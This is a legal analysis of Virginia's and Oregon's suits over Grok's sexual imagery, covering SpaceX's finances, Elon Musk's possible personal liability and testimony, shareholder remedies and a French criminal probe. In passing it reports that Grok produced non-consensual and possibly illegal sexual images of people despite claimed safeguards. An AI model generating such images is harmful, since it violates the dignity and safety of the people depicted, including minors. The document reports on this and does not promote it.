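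The group is spending that cash quickly. XTB reports capital spending of $18.3 billion in the second quarter, mostly on AI infrastructure. The group's debt had been $29.1 billion at the end of March, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, although that figure may not include the same leases. It lost $541 million on revenue of $7.8 billion in the second quarter, according to Fortune (2026). None of this suggests the group would struggle to pay a penalty of a few hundred million dollars.

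But those figures are for the whole group, and SpaceX itself probably holds most of the cash because it sold about $75 billion of shares in June. If Virginia won only against SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, it could pursue that company's bank accounts, equipment and unpaid customer bills, but not the proceeds of SpaceX's share sale.

It is hard to tell how much SpaceXSI and X Corp. could pay by themselves, because the published results cover lines of business, not individual companies. The AI segment signed cloud contracts worth $14.1 billion in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE. SpaceXSI has substantial income from those contracts that a state could pursue if a SpaceXSI company is the seller, but not if SpaceX is.

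The debts xAI had when SpaceX bought it are now a smaller obstacle to the states collecting money. Because SpaceX refinanced, the old lenders, including noteholders who had first claim on the assets backing their notes, probably no longer compete with the states for payment.

SpaceX may have replaced them as a creditor of its subsidiaries. If it lent the subsidiaries the money for the repayment instead of investing it in them, they now owe SpaceX, which could compete with the states for their assets if they failed. US bankruptcy law also generally ranks penalties behind ordinary debts when a company is liquidated, so the states could be among the last to be paid.

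SpaceX's $354 million litigation reserve gives little indication of what these cases might cost. It covers only losses that were "probable and reasonably estimable" in August, according to MLex, and Swift gives no separate figure for Grok's images. Accounting rules require a company to record such losses before it pays them, but recording them doesn't set cash aside or limit what a court can award. The reserve also predates Virginia's warning by two months, so SpaceX's next quarterly report may contain a different total.

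SpaceX might pay its subsidiaries' judgments even if no court ordered it to. It has spent billions on its AI business and would be unlikely to let Virginia seize Grok's computers over a judgment it could easily afford. But paying would be a commercial decision, and SpaceX could refuse if the penalties were larger than the business was worth.

The states could get money from SpaceX through a settlement, without a ruling on its liability. Both laws let an attorney general accept an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise that a court can approve and enforce. It can include payments and is not an admission of wrongdoing. In Oregon, if a company fails to pay money it promised in an approved assurance, the assurance can become an enforceable judgment for the unpaid amount. SpaceX could sign an assurance and guarantee its subsidiaries' payments while still denying that it misled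 anyone about Grok.

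## Elon Musk's exposure as chief executive and controlling shareholder

Virginia and Oregon have not sued Musk, but the cases could affect him in four ways. The states could add him as a defendant and try to prove he is personally liable. An injunction against his companies could restrict what he tells their employees to do. The states could question him under oath and use his posts as evidence. A large judgment could reduce the value of his SpaceX shares, though it is very unlikely to cost him control of the company. Having to testify is the most likely of these.

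### When a chief executive is personally liable

Limited liability protects Musk as a shareholder, however many shares he holds, but not from liability for his own wrongdoing as an officer. If a chief executive writes an advertisement that he knows is false, he and the company can both be liable for it.

Executives can be personally liable for deceptive advertisements they did not write. Federal courts developed the test for this liability in cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In *FTC v. Ross* (2014), the federal appeals court based in Richmond upheld a judgment of about $163 million against Kristy Ross, a vice president of a company that used fake virus scans to frighten people into buying security software. The FTC had to show that she took part in the deception or had authority to control it. It also had to show that she knew about the deception, was recklessly indifferent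 to the truth or deliberately avoided learning it.

The same approach can apply to executives of large, legitimate companies. In September 2025 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that two Amazon executives would be personally liable if the FTC proved its case about how Amazon signed people up for Prime. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion the following week.

Under the federal test, the states could easily prove Musk's authority over Grok and X, and the dispute would be over what he knew. But that test does not bind state judges applying state laws, and a stricter judge might require proof that he took part. The Oregon Supreme Court held in *Cortez v. Nacco Material Handling Group* (2014) that people who run an LLC are protected from its debts but not from claims over their own negligence.

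Oregon would probably have an easier case against Musk than Virginia would. Oregon's consumer law applies to any "person", which includes individuals as well as companies. Virginia would have to show that Musk was himself a "supplier". He advertised Grok constantly to his followers on X, but he could reply that his companies sold and licensed it.

### What Virginia would have to prove about Musk

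Virginia alleges that Musk led the decision to build Grok's strategy around sexual content. In its complaint, quoted by The Record, the state says that he and his colleagues "saw a market opportunity for more profits" while the rest of the industry was worrying about abuse. Attorney General Jones was less specific in his public statement, blaming xAI and "Grok's creators".

Proving the allegation would not prove that Musk deceived anyone. Companies may sell adult content, and a chief executive who openly tells customers that his chatbot is more permissive than its rivals does not mislead them about that. The strategy becomes part of a deception if Musk also told the public that Grok had safeguards he knew it lacked, or knew that his companies were making that claim.

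The states' best evidence would be a message in which Musk approved X's January announcement after an engineer had told him the new block did not work. Evidence that he had opposed safeguards would also help. CNN reported in January, citing an unnamed source, that shortly before the surge he had complained to xAI staff about restrictions on Grok's image generator. The report supports the allegation about strategy, but the states would need a witness willing to testify to the complaint. Former employees such as Devin Kim, the engineer who says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, may know whether internal warnings reached Musk.

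On 14 January, Musk wrote on X that he was not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok, "literally zero", and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. The first statement would be hard to use against him because it covers only what he knew and only naked images, while many of the images that researchers counted showed people in underwear or swimwear. The second is a claim about how Grok works. If Grok was still producing illegal images that week and Musk knew it, the post would be better evidence of personal deception than any decision he made about "Spicy" mode.

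### Zuckerberg and the founders of Character.AI

Courts have been reluctant to hold technology founders personally liable for harm to young users. In November 2024 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, dismissed claims that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was personally liable for concealing Instagram's risks to children. The families who sued called him the guiding spirit behind the concealment. The judge held that control over a company's activities was not enough to make him liable and that the families had not described what he personally did to conceal the risks.

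A New Mexico judge also removed Zuckerberg from that state's consumer protection case in 2024. The state still won the $375 million verdict against Meta, so it did not need him as a defendant to obtain a large penalty.

The founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, were not dismissed so early from a similar case. Megan Garcia sued them, the company and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The founders argued that Florida's courts had no jurisdiction over them. In May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss them at that stage and let Garcia gather evidence on jurisdiction. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the founders were liable.

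Virginia's allegation that Musk led a particular decision is more specific than the failed claims against Zuckerberg. But Judge Gonzalez Rogers was looking for a personal role in the concealment, and a role in designing the product might not have satisfied her. Virginia would do better to build any claim against Musk around his January posts.

### Why the states may have left him out

Writing for the Consumer Federation of America in January, Winters (2026) urged enforcers, including the states, to look beyond the companies and hold individuals accountable. Winters said Grok's images resulted from "foreseeable and purposeful choices by individuals at the company".

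Neither attorney general has publicly explained why Musk is not a defendant. One likely reason is jurisdiction. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a court must assess each defendant's own ties to the state, so a Virginia court would not have jurisdiction over Musk merely because it had jurisdiction over X Corp. The Florida reporter and editor in that case could be sued in California because they had aimed an article at an actress who lived and worked there. Musk addressed his posts about Grok to the whole world, and he would argue that he had not aimed them at Virginia or Oregon.

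Suing Musk would also have added months of argument but little money, since the companies can pay any likely penalty. It could have made the cases look more political, because both attorneys general are Democrats and Musk is a prominent opponent of their party. These explanations are only plausible, and the states may have wanted to see the companies' internal messages first.

The plaintiffs can still try to add Musk as a defendant. In Virginia, they would need the judge's permission, which judges are supposed to grant generously. Oregon's rules let a plaintiff amend its complaint once without permission before the defendants respond. After that, the plaintiff needs the judge's permission or the defendants' consent.

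Waiting too long to add Musk as a defendant is risky. The District of Columbia sued Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal in December 2018 and tried to add Mark Zuckerberg almost three years later. The judge refused in March 2022, partly because of the delay, and the District had to file a separate lawsuit against him. Virginia and Oregon would be wise to decide soon after they receive the companies' messages whether to add Musk.

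### What a court order would require of Musk

An injunction against SpaceXSI would bind Musk as one of its officers even if he were not a party to the case. In *Wilson v. United States* (1911), the Supreme Court said that an order to a corporation is in effect an order to the people in charge of it. A court can punish them for contempt if they prevent the company from obeying or fail to take steps within their power to make it obey.

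If Musk told an engineer to remove a filter that the order required, the court could fine him personally and, in a serious case, jail him until he complied. He could also be held in contempt if he knew the filter had failed, had the authority to have it repaired and did nothing. He would not be in contempt just because a user found a way around the filter that nobody at the company knew about.

Musk has these duties because he is an officer. If he gave up his posts at SpaceXSI and remained only SpaceX's controlling shareholder, he would not have to make SpaceXSI comply, but he still could not knowingly help it disobey.

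### Testimony and public statements

The companies will probably resist any attempt to question Musk. Under the apex doctrine, many American courts limit depositions (questioning under oath before trial) of top executives. The side seeking a deposition may have to show that the executive has first-hand knowledge others lack, and that it has tried easier ways of getting the information. These limits prevent lawyers from using demands on a chief executive's time as leverage in disputes he knows nothing about.

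Virginia's allegation that Musk led the decision about sexual content helps the state seek his testimony, even though he is not a defendant. If he led that decision, he knows why he made it. The companies can answer that the engineers know how the safeguards worked, and that the states should question them first. The states can also require each company to choose someone to testify on its behalf about listed topics, such as who could change @grok's settings. A judge would probably want the states to do that before questioning Musk.

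In 2023 a California judge tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, who was driving a Tesla using Autopilot. Huang's family wanted to ask Musk about his public claims for Autopilot. Tesla replied that Musk could not remember the details and that recordings of him might not be genuine, because public figures like him are often the subject of deepfakes. The judge called that argument "deeply troubling". Tesla later settled.

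Neither court could ordinarily make Musk travel from Texas to testify at trial, but the states' lawyers could record his deposition there and play it to the jury. Other executives have testified in person. Zuckerberg, who was not a defendant, testified before a Los Angeles jury in February 2026 in a young woman's case against Meta and Google.

The states don't need Musk's cooperation to use his posts. Courts usually exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. But a company's opponent can use a statement by one of the company's agents if it concerned the agent's job and was made while the agent still held that job. Musk's January posts about Grok are therefore probably usable against X.AI Corp., which the City of Baltimore says he was running. They are harder to use against SpaceX because, although he was its chief executive too, Grok was not yet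 part of its business.

The picture of himself in a bikini that Musk shared on 31 December shows that he knew Grok could make such images and was happy to publicize it, but not that he knew people were making them of women without their consent. His post of 3 January, which warned that users who made illegal content would face consequences, is better evidence that he knew about the abuse by then.

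Musk's private messages may matter more. The companies must preserve any that are relevant, including messages on his own phone if they can obtain them. If they lose relevant messages they should have kept, a judge could penalize them and in some circumstances tell the jury to assume the messages were unfavourable to the companies.

### Musk's votes and shares

According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the June share sale. SpaceX based that figure on the same number of shares and price as in the actual sale. If the banks also used their full option to buy extra shares, he would hold 82.3%.

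Musk's share of SpaceX's equity is much smaller than his share of the votes. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) puts his holding in April at about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes. The June sale increased the number of shares by about 4%, which would have reduced his equity stake to about 40% if nothing else had changed.

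The gap exists because SpaceX has two classes of shares. Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each, while Class B shares have ten. Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board, and Musk holds most of the Class B votes. In June, the Council of Institutional Investors (2026), whose members include public pension funds, wrote to SpaceX arguing that investors' votes should be proportional to their holdings.

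A judgment against SpaceX would reduce Musk's wealth only by lowering the value of his shares. If the two states won a combined $10 billion, far more than seems likely, and SpaceX's value fell by the same amount, Musk would lose about $4 billion. That is just over half of one percent of what his shares were worth at the listing price, roughly $700 billion. A penalty the size of New Mexico's verdict against Meta would cost him about $150 million.

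Whether the states win against SpaceX or its subsidiaries makes little difference to Musk's wealth. If SpaceXSI paid a $1 billion penalty, SpaceX would own a company worth $1 billion less, and SpaceX's shareholders, including Musk, would bear that loss. The choice of defendant would matter more if a penalty against a subsidiary exceeded the subsidiary's value, because SpaceX could then refuse to pay the rest.

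No penalty in these lawsuits would take away Musk's shareholder votes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission did make him give up a position in 2018, but it had sued him personally. It accused him of misleading investors by posting that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. Musk settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $20 million. He stepped down as Tesla's chairman for three years but stayed on as chief executive and kept his shares.

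That settlement also required Tesla to approve some of his posts before he published them. Virginia and Oregon could seek a similar term in a settlement with SpaceXSI and X Corp., requiring a lawyer to check Musk's claims about Grok's safeguards. This would address the alleged deception more directly than removing him from a position.

### Who would pay if Musk were liable

If the states sued Musk and won, he might not have to pay the whole amount himself. Companies often agree to indemnify their officers, which means covering the legal bills and sometimes the judgments that result from their work. Texas law allows SpaceX to do this for an officer who acted in good faith and reasonably believed his official actions were in the company's best interests. It also requires SpaceX to pay the reasonable expenses of an officer who defeats the claim completely.

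A finding that Musk knowingly lied about Grok would make it hard to argue that he acted in good faith, and so hard to justify indemnifying him. A finding only that he should have known his conduct was unlawful, which is Oregon's lower standard, would leave more room for indemnification. For statements he made in January as head of X.AI Corp., he would seek indemnification first from that company, under Nevada law, which has a similar good-faith rule.

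If SpaceX paid a $100 million penalty for him, Musk would still bear about $40 million of it through his shares, and the other shareholders would bear the rest. In a settlement, the states could try to bar him from accepting reimbursement for his penalty, as the Securities and Exchange Commission routinely does with people who settle with it.

Insurance for directors and officers can also cover legal costs and some settlements. Texas lets a company buy insurance even for liabilities it could not indemnify, but these policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud once a court has established it, and many do not cover fines. Such a policy would help Musk most by paying his lawyers.

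### Why SpaceX's shareholders could do little

Shareholders who blamed Musk for a large judgment would normally consider a derivative suit, but SpaceX has made such suits almost impossible. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues a company's directors or officers on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company.

SpaceX's bylaws require a shareholder to own at least 3% of the stock before suing on the company's behalf. Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* puts the cost of that stake at about $53 billion. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* gives $37 billion, based on an earlier, lower valuation of SpaceX. A group of pension fund officials thought it likely that only Musk could meet the requirement, according to Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*. Deminor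 has an interest in the matter because it finances lawsuits by investors, but the cost of a 3% stake supports the officials' view.

Texas has allowed these thresholds only since 2025, when it passed Senate Bill 29. In the first important test, a federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit in March by the owner of 100 shares in Southwest Airlines, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026). The shareholder had objected to the end of the airline's free baggage policy before Southwest adopted a 3% threshold. Texas's state appeals courts could still disagree with the ruling.

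According to The Texas Lawbook, the 2025 law also created presumptions in favour of directors and officers. To overcome them, even a shareholder with 3% would have to prove something as serious as fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law, so carelessness about Grok's filters would not be enough. Texas also generally requires derivative plaintiffs to have owned their shares when the alleged wrong happened, so people who bought in June could not sue over SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February.

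Investors could instead claim that SpaceX misled them about Grok, causing them to overpay for their shares. They would ordinarily do this through a class action, because few people would hire a lawyer over a $2,000 loss. SpaceX's bylaws ban class actions in both court and arbitration and waive the right to a jury, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026).

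These bylaws bind shareholders but not Virginia or Oregon. A state does not need to own SpaceX stock to enforce its consumer law, and the ban on class actions does not limit the penalties it can seek. The attorneys general can therefore put more legal pressure on Musk's companies than most SpaceX shareholders can.

### The French criminal investigation

In France, by contrast, prosecutors have sought to question Musk himself. They began investigating X's algorithms in January 2025 and later extended the investigation to Grok. On 3 February 2026, the day after SpaceX's purchase of xAI took effect, investigators searched X's offices in Paris. Prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. X denied wrongdoing and called the search political.

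The suspected offences include crimes for which individuals can go to prison, such as complicity in distributing sexual images of children and the spread of sexual deepfakes. The prosecutors summoned Musk and Yaccarino as the people who managed X in law or in fact. If the evidence shows that Musk really ran X, the prosecutors would not have to establish which of his companies he was working for, but Virginia and Oregon must do so in their claims against SpaceX.

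A summons is not a charge, though, and French prosecutors would have to prove more than Virginia or Oregon would, because complicity requires knowingly helping with the crime. Musk could have misled customers about Grok's safeguards without knowingly helping anyone distribute images of children. French courts can try a defendant who does not appear, but they would struggle to make an American living in Texas serve a sentence.

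The French investigation could also complicate his testimony in the United States. A witness can normally refuse to answer a question if the answer might help convict him of a crime. But in *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Supreme Court held that this right does not cover the fear of prosecution in another country. Musk therefore could not refuse to answer questions about Grok in the Virginia or Oregon case merely because prosecutors in Paris might use his answers against him.
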